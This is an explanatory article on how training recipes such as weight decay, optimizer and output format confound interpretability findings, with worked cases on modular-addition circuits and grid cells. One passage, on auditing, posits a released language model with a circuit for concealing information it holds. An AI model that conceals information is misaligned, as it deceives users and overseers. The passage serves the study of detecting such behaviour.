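# Training hyperparameters as hidden confounders in interpretability findings

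## How a training recipe can distort an interpretability finding

Interpretability researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to work out how the networks produce their outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore examine the finished network and describe what they find, such as a group of units that performs addition or a direction in the network's internal state that goes with refusing a request.

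Many interpretability findings rest on one network, or on a few networks trained the same way. If another optimizer or twice as much training would have changed a finding, it depends partly on the training recipe, meaning all the choices about how to train a given architecture. The researchers may instead have attributed it to the task, the architecture or their interpretability tools.

### How training works

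A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture is the number of layers, the number of units (or neurons) in each, and how information passes between them. Its activations are the values that the units take on a particular input.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, often many thousands of times. At each step, the network processes some examples, and the loss is computed as a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. The gradient gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move.

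Most recipes add weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, write one step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla \ell(w_t) - \eta\lambda w_t$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\nabla \ell$ for the gradient on the current example, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the last term takes a thousandth off every weight at every step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. Adam, a popular optimizer, also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and there it matters whether the decay joins the gradient before the rescaling (coupled decay) or acts apart from it (decoupled decay, as in the variant AdamW).

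D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay helps by changing the course of training, rather than by penalizing large weights and so favouring simpler solutions, as the traditional account holds. In their experiment with image classifiers, runs that began with different learning rates ended with the same training loss and the same overall weight size, but different test errors. So two networks can differ even when they match on the entire quantity that training minimizes.

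Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, which discourages solutions that depend on any single unit. *LUMA* (2026), a classifier that searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, uses dropout on 64 units, each dropped with probability one half. Data augmentation alters the training examples instead. *OUIDecay* (2026), a study of weight decay in image networks, applies random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and random erasing to photographs of cars. This makes cues that are destroyed by cropping or colour changes less useful to the network.

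Hyperparameters are settings that somebody picks before training begins, such as the strength of weight decay, the dropout rate and the learning rate. The seed, a number that fixes the random initial weights and usually the order of the data, is different because nobody expects one seed to be better than another. A refit is a new run with the same recipe and a different seed.

### Tools for looking inside

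*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation made up of some components and the connections that carry information between them. Researchers find circuits by intervening on activations. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or its average value and measure how much the behaviour degrades. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check how the output changes. Automated methods test each connection in this way and discard those whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. The resulting circuit is rarely complete, and typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance according to Barez and colleagues.

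A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many entries active at once. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, will match one recognizable concept.

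The logit lens takes a state from the middle of the network and passes it through the final output layer, as though the computation had stopped there. In a language model, this gives a list of words at each layer. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that researchers have used these lists to argue that multilingual models pass through English before reaching an answer. The method assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format that the output layer uses, which may not be true.

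Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs. Researchers often compute this vector as the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. If adding the vector makes refusals more common, its direction has some causal influence on refusal, though it may be only a small part of the mechanism.

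### Confounder or unexamined condition

The word "confounder" comes from the study of cause and effect. In *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, Ikram (2019) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives the more familiar test, which requires that the variable affect the outcome independently, be associated with the exposure without being an effect of it, and not lie on the path from exposure to outcome.

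Suppose researchers compare an older convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The convolutional network was trained with SGD on lightly cropped photographs, and the transformer with AdamW and heavy colour distortion. Probes recover the shape of objects easily from the transformer and poorly from the convolutional network, so the researchers conclude that the transformer architecture favours shape. But the colour distortion might have produced the same difference in either architecture, because it makes colour a less reliable cue.

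Here architecture is the exposure and the recovered shape information is the outcome. The year, the team's habits and the code it had available influence its choice of both architecture and recipe. These common causes affect the outcome through the recipe, which therefore lies on a confounding path. The recipe is not itself a common cause, because teams don't choose an architecture based on the colour distortion used in training. But it is a confounder under the wider definition in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, which includes any variable on a confounding path that blocks the path when an analyst holds it fixed. Researchers can control for the recipe by training both architectures in the same way.

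Matching how models are trained can change an interpretability finding. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes work by Conwell, Prince, Kay, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), who compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at images. When training was matched, convolutional networks and vision transformers corresponded about equally well to the human visual system. The training objective and the training images mattered more than the architecture.

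An architecture can limit which training recipes work. If the transformer fails to train at all with the convolutional network's learning rate, for example, the learning rate is partly an effect of the architecture. It then lies on the causal path from architecture to outcome, so it is not a confounder. Holding it fixed shows what the architecture does at that learning rate, which is a narrower question than what happens when people switch architectures in practice.

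In a second invented case, a team trains ten small transformers to sort short lists. All ten use AdamW, the same weight decay and the same number of steps, but each has a different seed. The team finds the same two-part circuit in all ten by ablation and writes that transformers sort lists this way. The recipe is the same for every network, so it cannot explain any difference between them and is not a confounder. Studying only cases with the same value of a possible confounder is a standard way to control confounding in epidemiology, where it is called restriction.

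The team's finding has an unexamined condition, the training recipe. The evidence covers only transformers trained with that recipe, and an eleventh seed would not broaden it. The team cannot say that any transformer trained on the task will learn this circuit, because that claim includes runs that nobody has done. People often call this confounding as well, but the fix is different. The team must either train with other recipes or claim less.

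### What a recipe can change

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a network's algorithm, the procedure it uses to compute its answer, from its circuit, the implementation of that procedure in particular neurons. "Mechanism" usually covers both. A training recipe might change the algorithm, or it might change only the circuit. It might also change neither and affect only how well the interpretability tool reveals them.

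**A different algorithm.** The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two main procedures. Both place each number at an angle on a circle. In the Clock algorithm the network multiplies coordinates so as to add the two angles. In the Pizza algorithm it averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The scores that the two procedures give to a candidate answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$ differ by one factor:

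$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

where $w$ is a frequency that the network settles on during training. The extra factor shrinks the score when the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet.

This is weaker evidence about recipes than it may look. Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended mostly on its width and on a setting that Zhong and colleagues added to control how much of the attention mechanism stayed active, and both are features of the architecture. An experiment by Chan and colleagues (2022), described by Barez and colleagues, is a better example of a change in the recipe alone. The distribution of the training data determined how transformers solved synthetic sequence tasks. When items came in bursts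 and many classes were rare, the networks learned to pick up the answer from examples in the input. When the same content was spread evenly, they stored the answers in their weights.

**The same algorithm in a different circuit.** Sager and colleagues also used modular addition, in a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. They compared ordinary training with Adam to a version that rescales the gradient so that every neuron in the layer receives a learning signal of equal size, its direction unchanged. To measure how widely the computation spreads, they took the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed an effective number of neurons,

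$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

which equals 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of equal size and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight. Ordinary training gave about 154 and the equalized version about 254. Both networks computed sums with the same periodic functions, and in each case a fitted trigonometric formula, with no network attached, classified every held-out pair correctly.

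An ablation study would give very different results on these two networks. With ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no outgoing weight, so deleting one of them would have almost no effect. The equalized network tolerated random deletions better, but the ordinary one tolerated more deliberate pruning. A researcher who studied only the ordinary network might well conclude that modular addition needs only a small circuit, when in fact the training made the circuit small.

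In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied a method related to the logit lens to vision transformers. They passed each image patch's internal state through the network's classification layer and checked whether patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than patches in the background. Object patches scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a widely used model, but in only 6.4% for a version of the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights whose near neighbours also have low loss. For most images, the second model's background patches scored higher than its object patches, even though all the classifiers in the comparison were accurate.

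This can happen because training applies the classification layer only to a separate summary token, so the loss does not require individual patches to produce meaningful predictions when passed through that layer. The change in training may have altered how the networks classify images as well as what this tool detects, and the two percentages do not rule that out. Still, a researcher using only this tool would have reported opposite findings about the same architecture, depending on the training recipe.

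### Why equal accuracy does not help

Networks with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in other ways, because accuracy only measures how often the top-scoring answer is right. Checking that the networks perform equally well is still worthwhile, since it rules out the possibility that one is worse at the task.

The Pizza score has a factor that the Clock score lacks, but this factor is the same for every candidate $c$, so it scales all the scores together and never changes which candidate scores highest. Zhong and colleagues compared a typical network of each kind, and both had perfect accuracy. Their accuracy differed only when the researchers reduced the networks' number representations to the three most important circles. The Clock network still got everything right, while the Pizza network fell to 91.4%.

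The networks in Sager and colleagues' main comparison differed slightly in test accuracy (99.8% against 97.6%), which could explain some of the difference in their circuits. A follow-up experiment largely addresses this concern. They took networks that had already learned the task and continued training them with a different training rule. This redistributed the computation across the neurons without changing test accuracy.

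Results from interpretability tools can also be misleading. Schaffer and colleagues proved that, for one simple classification task, a one-layer transformer can implement the best possible rule in infinitely many ways. Some of these give the expected patch map and some give the inverted one. The networks make identical decisions on every input, so no accuracy test can tell them apart.

Similar final accuracy can also hide large differences in training speed. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, a 2026 study, varied weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0 in small networks that grok, meaning that they generalize abruptly long after fitting their training data. All fifteen conditions ended above 97% mean test accuracy, but the baseline network needed about 157,000 steps to generalize at the weakest decay and about 25,000 at the strongest. A researcher who compared these two runs at 50,000 steps would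 be comparing a network that had generalized with one that had not, and might mistake the difference for an effect of weight decay on the final mechanism.

Matching models on accuracy, or even on a specific behaviour, does not rule out the training recipe as a confounder. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines language models deliberately trained to have a known quirk so that interpretability tools can be tested on them. The researchers matched the strength of the quirk within each model family, but how easily the tools could detect it still varied widely with the training objective.

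## Say which models the finding is meant to cover

Researchers who find a mechanism have to decide which networks their claim covers, because that determines what else they must train and examine. For example, the ten sorting transformers from the previous section shared a training recipe and differed only in their seeds. The team could claim that these ten networks sort with the two-part circuit, that any network trained with this recipe does, that small transformers do, or that anything able to sort short lists does. The team's ablations directly support only the claim about the ten networks.

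### Four scopes and the evidence for each

Each broader claim requires the team to vary something that it could hold fixed for a narrower one.

| Scope | What the team would be claiming | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model | One particular network sorts with the circuit | Interventions on that network, with results that hold up when the team repeats the measurement |
| This recipe | Networks of this architecture, trained this way, learn the circuit | The same result in several refits |
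| This architecture | Small transformers learn the circuit however people train them | Refits under several recipes |
| Any network that learns the task | Learning to sort short lists produces the circuit | Several architectures, each under several recipes, and preferably an argument for why the task leads there |

A claim about every network that learns a task is much easier to refute than to support. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks learn modular addition without the Clock algorithm, and one such network is enough to refute the idea that the task requires it, while no number of Clock networks could have proved it. Researchers who claim only that a task usually produces a mechanism have to say how often, and among which networks.

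Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a problem of samples and populations. A psychologist tests a few hundred people, who should be representative, to learn about people in general. Interpretability researchers also study a few cases and hope to learn about many, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and allows that the list could be longer. It has to be longer for questions about training recipes, since two networks that differed only in weight decay would otherwise count as the same model.

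Seeds can be drawn at random, so ten refits with different seeds are a fair, if small, sample of what a recipe produces. Recipes can't be sampled this way. People use the ones that perform well or that they already have code for, and Trott notes that the models available for study mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests. If a finding holds under five recipes, how far it extends depends on why the researchers chose those five.

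Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often make these choices without noticing. Averaging a result over seeds treats the details peculiar to one seed as noise. Their example is data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples that come late in training have more influence on the finished model, so an example's influence on one particular model can differ from its average influence across models trained with the same recipe on reshuffled data. Biderman and colleagues find that published work often confuses the two.

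They also report that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single point in training. Much research on "language models" likewise uses models whose training text is at least 90% English, and under a convention called the Bender Rule, authors should state which languages they studied. Authors could state the training recipe just as easily.

Studying one network in more detail doesn't show that a finding applies to other networks. A team could describe every connection in one sorting transformer without learning whether another works the same way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat what a component does and what stays the same across seeds and conditions as separate questions.

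### When one model is enough

Suppose a company is about to release a language model and asks an auditor whether it ever conceals information it has. The auditor finds a circuit that does this. Whether the same circuit would develop if the model were retrained doesn't matter to users, because they will never use the retrained version. A harmful mechanism that appears in one training run out of a hundred is still a serious finding if that run produced the released model. The auditor usually couldn't check other runs anyway, because the developers of most models don't release versions trained with other seeds.

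This is a good argument, and people who want broader claims largely accept it. Trott says that research that aims only to describe individual cases doesn't need to generalize. Biderman and colleagues agree that explaining one model's behaviour is useful for product assurance and compliance, but consider it limited as science because it doesn't explain why the model developed the behaviour.

Trott argues that researchers will need general claims even once automated tools can map each new model with little effort, because they will still need a way to describe how the maps resemble one another and differ. This matters to scientists, but an auditor with one model to check can ignore it.

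A finding with a narrow scope still needs strong evidence about the model itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a circuit computes a function is a claim about causal influence within the model. A successful probe is not enough to support that claim. The measurement also has to be repeatable, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable results can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

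Auditors may also rely on broad claims without making any themselves. An auditor who trusts a detector because it worked on other models is assuming that it generalizes across training recipes, and *The Model Organism Lottery* gives some reason to doubt that. If the company fine-tunes the model after the audit, the audit describes a version that is no longer in use.

### Say what is supposed to recur

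A claim about more than one network also has to state in what respect the networks agree. Trott proposes five possibilities, which he calls axes of correspondence:

- Functional: components do the same job, wherever they are in the network.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
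- Configurational: they occupy a similar region, or form a similar shape, in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards shared function as the minimum criterion, and probably the only strictly necessary one, for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other criteria strengthens the case and can show what constrains a mechanism.

Trott tried two of the axes on attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, for each token (a word or piece of a word), spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and draws information from them in those proportions. Some heads put most of their weight on the token immediately before. To find them, Trott scored each head on each sentence by averaging the weight it put on the previous token, over every token after the first. A score of 0.7 means that the head gives 70% of its attention, on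 average, to the previous token.

The networks came from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. He used sentences from ten English stories to measure every head at 16 points in training.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

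Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the layer varied even more across model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the smallest Pythia model for heads involved in interpreting ambiguous words. The ability developed similarly in every seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied. The section on seeds covers how stable heads are across refits in general.

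So it is reasonable to claim that Pythia models develop previous-token heads at around step 1,000, but not that these heads are in layer 3, even for one size of one model family. The timing claim has limits too, because all 36 networks learned from the same data and Trott did not test whether the onset would stay near step 1,000 with, for example, a different learning rate or optimizer. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so whether they do the same job in each network (the functional axis) remains untested.

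### Grid cells: a claim about a task that depended on the recipe

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal stands at any of the points in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or a few particular locations. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

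One way to investigate why the brain would use such an odd pattern is to train an artificial network on path integration, without training it to produce grid cells, and see whether they appear. Several groups reported that they did. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". A 2020 preprint by Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues used the phrase "arise generically". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, collected these statements and named the claim the path integration hypothesis. Read literally, the hypothesis is that networks that learn the task develop grid cells, which is the widest of the four scopes.

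Three of the four authors had tested the hypothesis a year earlier, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022). They simulated an animal wandering around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward, received the animal's starting position and then its velocity at each moment. The network had to report where the animal was.

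Somebody has to choose the format of that report. It can be a pair of coordinates, or a distance and an angle. It can also be the activity of a set of artificial place cells, each most active near its own preferred location, and then somebody has to choose the shape of their response as well. The simplest is a Gaussian, a smooth bump that fades to zero. Another is a centre-surround shape, in which a ring of suppressed activity surrounds the bump. One way to write it is as a difference of two Gaussians,

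$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the preferred location, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ are the widths of the bump and the surround, and $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$ are their strengths. This choice is part of the training recipe, because it fixes the objective that the network learns from.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the recurrent architecture, activation function, optimizer, output format, dropout, weight penalty and seed, among other things. They mapped each unit's average activity across the arena and scored the map for hexagonal symmetry. Their standard was lenient, counting a network as possibly having grid cells if just one unit scored high. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks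 learned to track position, and only about 10% of those had grid-like units.

Whether grids emerged depended mostly on the output format. They emerged with a particular centre-surround shape called a difference of softmaxes, but not with coordinates, distance and angle, or Gaussian place cells. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal strengths, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying code used the softmax version. When they trained networks on the target the papers described, they got no grids.

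Schaeffer and colleagues report that, even with the favourable shape, grids appeared when the place cells were 12 cm wide but disappeared at 11 cm or 13 cm. In a dense search over differences of Gaussians, one of 1,086 runs matched the grid scores of the softmax version, and two refits with the same settings but different seeds did not. They also tried more realistic place cells, with varied widths and several preferred locations each. Those networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

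The 10% figure depends on which settings were swept, and this sweep concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. It therefore can't be read as the probability that a path-integrating network has grid cells. But the sweep also found thousands of networks that do the task without grid cells, which is enough to refute the widest claim.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, make a more qualified claim than the 2020 preprint did. They drop "generically" from the corresponding sentence of the summary and write that grids arise "under simple biologically plausible constraints", namely that units cannot have negative activity and that place cells have a centre-surround shape.

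Sorscher and colleagues trained three quite different architectures, one of which did no path integration. With broad place cells and no surround, all three learned square grids. Adding the surround gave irregular patterns, and also banning negative activity gave hexagonal grids, again in all three. They take this agreement as evidence that their finding is general.

Their theory explains the pattern by isolating a problem that all three networks share. Each must find a map $g$ of a unit's activity over the arena from which it can reconstruct the place cells' activity $P$:

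$$\min_g \; \lVert P - g g^{T} P \rVert^2 + \sigma(g) \quad \text{subject to } g^{T} g = 1$$

The first term measures how much of the place cells' activity the map fails to reproduce, and $\sigma(g)$ penalizes negative activity. If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, the first term favours waves at the strongest spatial frequency in that shape. For a Gaussian, that frequency is zero, so the best map is flat. The surround cancels the low frequencies, so the strongest frequency is above zero and the best map repeats across the arena. Waves in many directions fit equally well, but the penalty on negative activity favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

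Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues also responded to the sweep in a November 2022 preprint, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group took the sweep as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for its results. On that view, the theory is confirmed when a network without centre-surround targets fails to develop hexagonal grids. The group also showed that grids persisted for place cells between 11 and 13 cm wide, and provided new code in which Gaussian place cells produced regular lattices.

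In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues reply that researchers chose targets that already contained the grid pattern and then credited path integration. They say this was always their complaint, not fine-tuning. Velocity does not appear in the theory, and a simple network with no velocity input can develop grids from the same targets. They call it a theory of the targets, which fairly describes the equation above.

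Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the width test with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024, to match the settings that Sorscher and colleagues had published. Grids were still highly sensitive to width over a range of 8 to 20 cm. With the new Gaussian code, the lattices were square and formed in a layer with 50% dropout. When they reduced the dropout, or replaced the Adam optimizer with SGD, the lattices disappeared but the networks still tracked position. Someone who had tried only one optimizer on that model could easily have mistaken its effect for an effect of the task.

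The dispute continues, but both sides now accept that path integration alone does not produce grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington have their own model in this debate, though they thank members of both camps for reading drafts. They conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that also supports path integration and respects biological limits, which gives path integration a real but smaller role. Models without path integration can produce hexagonal units, but the grids point in different directions, often about 30 degrees apart. Training on path integration as well aligns them, as in the brain.

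The two groups still report opposite results for widths between 11 and 13 cm. Dorrell and Whittington don't think this sensitivity defeats the claim, because the brain could use the values that work. They are more troubled by the centre-surround shape, which fits real place cells less well than a plain Gaussian does. Sorscher and colleagues consider that shape biologically plausible, while Schaeffer and colleagues consider it an implausible choice made to get grids. Much of the argument therefore depends on what the "task" is. The claim fails if the task is to track position, but has decent support across several architectures if the task is to produce a narrow centre-surround place-cell code with nonnegative units. Even then, the sweeps suggest that "often, at suitable widths" would be safer than "generically".

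It is also unclear whether the grid units do the path integration in these networks. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from theirs, position tracking became much worse, while removing the least grid-like units had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington report that similar networks studied by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues could path integrate without their grid units. In those networks, units that respond in parallel bands seemed to do the path integration.

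## Decide what counts as the same mechanism

Suppose a team changes the optimizer, retrains a network, and finds that different neurons now compute the answer using a slightly different formula. Whether the mechanism has changed depends on what the team compares. Two training runs almost never produce the same mechanism if it compares individual weights, but any two networks that solve the task have the same one if it compares only inputs and outputs. The team can test whether a training change altered the mechanism once it has picked a level of description, usually somewhere between these two.

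Sun and Toneva (2026) prove part of this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat an interpretation as a simplified diagram of cause and effect inside a network. If two networks count as equivalent whenever their diagrams match at some level of detail, then any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent, because a researcher can draw both as the same single box that turns inputs into outputs. Trott's minimum criterion, shared function, needs a specified level too, because "adds two numbers" and "adds two angles" both describe a function.

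For example, Zhong and colleagues concluded that small transformers learn two different algorithms for modular addition, while a later group concluded that the algorithms are the same. Part of the disagreement is about the same pair of trained networks.

### The Clock algorithm

For modulus $p$ and frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. Both algorithms represent the number $a$ by the point at angle $wa$ on a circle:

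$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

With $k = 1$, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, as on a clock face. With a larger $k$, consecutive numbers are $k$ steps apart.

The Clock network multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs and combines the products:

$$\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos(w(a+b))$$
$$\sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb = \sin(w(a+b))$$

The result is a point at angle $w(a+b)$. Because the circle closes after a full turn, sums that differ by $p$ land on the same point, which is what modular addition requires. To read off the answer, the network multiplies this point's coordinates by those of each candidate $c$ and adds them up:

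$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

Multiplying one input by another is the difficult step, since most of a network only adds and rescales. Attention can do it because it multiplies information from the tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens.

### The Pizza algorithm

A network that cannot easily multiply can still average. The midpoint of the two input points is

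$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies at half the angle the network needs, or 180 degrees from that if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the correct angle in both cases, because the 180-degree difference becomes a full turn.

Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. If the midpoint has coordinates $(x, y)$, then

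$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b))$$

and the same subtraction on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Networks can compute absolute values easily with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Comparing the result with each candidate, as in the Clock algorithm, gives the Pizza score introduced earlier:

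$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Trained networks spread the doubling over many neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each neuron responds most to midpoints at one angle and adds most to the scores of candidates at twice that angle. The sum over neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve:

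$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In the network they studied most closely, the error of this approximation was between 3% and 5% for each of its four frequencies.

### Where a single frequency fails

With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each number is 30 degrees from the next, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint, which is at 15 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 30 degrees, which also gives 1.

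The midpoint is close to the centre, however, and the Pizza factor is $|\cos 105°|$, or about 0.26. The right answer therefore scores only 0.035 higher than the next-best answers, 0 and 2, compared with 0.13 higher for the Clock algorithm. A small error elsewhere in the network could change the Pizza answer without changing the Clock answer.

The Pizza algorithm fails on 9 and 3. They are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, the factor is zero, and all twelve candidates score zero. The pairs (8, 2) and (7, 1) have the same midpoint, although their sums are 10 and 8.

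More frequencies can help because each one arranges the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, for which no pair is exactly opposite and the factor never falls below about 0.027. When they kept only one circle in a typical Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, so the network relied on several.

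For modulus 12, adding more Pizza frequencies of the same kind does not fix the failure on inputs 9 and 3. Their difference is 6, so the factor is zero for every odd $k$. The factor is one for every even $k$, but these frequencies always give the candidates $c$ and $c + 6$ the same score, so the network cannot distinguish 0 from 6.

Zhong and colleagues found a different kind of helper in their trained networks, which they call an accompanying pizza. It places the numbers on a circle at twice the main frequency. The midpoint on this circle is already at angle $w(a+b)$ or directly opposite, so no doubling is needed, and the network uses it with its sign reversed:

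$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The companion is strongest where the main frequency is weakest. For 9 and 3, the first factor is $-\cos 180° = 1$, so candidate 0 scores 1 and candidate 6 scores −1.

A network with such companions can produce scores that look much more like Clock scores. Suppose the companion has 0.4 times the main frequency's weight. The combined factor is then $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| - 0.4\cos(w(a-b))$, which stays between 0.40 and about 0.71, whereas the plain Pizza factor runs from 0 to 1.

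Yip and colleagues observed this effect in a network with constant attention, the design that is supposed to produce a Pizza. They measured how well each formula fit the network's scores using $R^2$, the share of variation that a formula accounts for. The Clock formula fit the complete scores better, at 0.98 against 0.86. The Pizza formula was the better fit for the contribution from the absolute-value part of ReLU alone, at 0.99 against 0.85. A researcher could therefore reasonably call this network a Clock or a Pizza, depending on how much of it the comparison includes.

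The companions mattered less in the typical Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, where removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay pruned the companions during training. Both teams used AdamW, but Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, so the difference may come from the training recipe. Neither team tested this by varying weight decay.

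### How Zhong and colleagues told the two apart

To classify many trained networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two measures, each of which gives one value per network.

Gradient symmetricity tests whether a network adds or multiplies its inputs. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a candidate answer's score with respect to the representations of $a$ and $b$, averaged over many combinations of inputs and candidates. If a network uses only the sum $E_a + E_b$, the two gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing the representation of $a$ depends on $b$, so the gradients usually differ.

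Distance irrelevance tests for the Pizza factor. Write $L_{a,b}$ for the score of the correct answer to $a + b$. The measure is

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ over all pairs}}$$

In an ideal Pizza network, pairs with the same difference all get the same correct score, so $q$ is 0. If the difference doesn't affect the score, $q$ is close to 1.

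| Typical network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Normal attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

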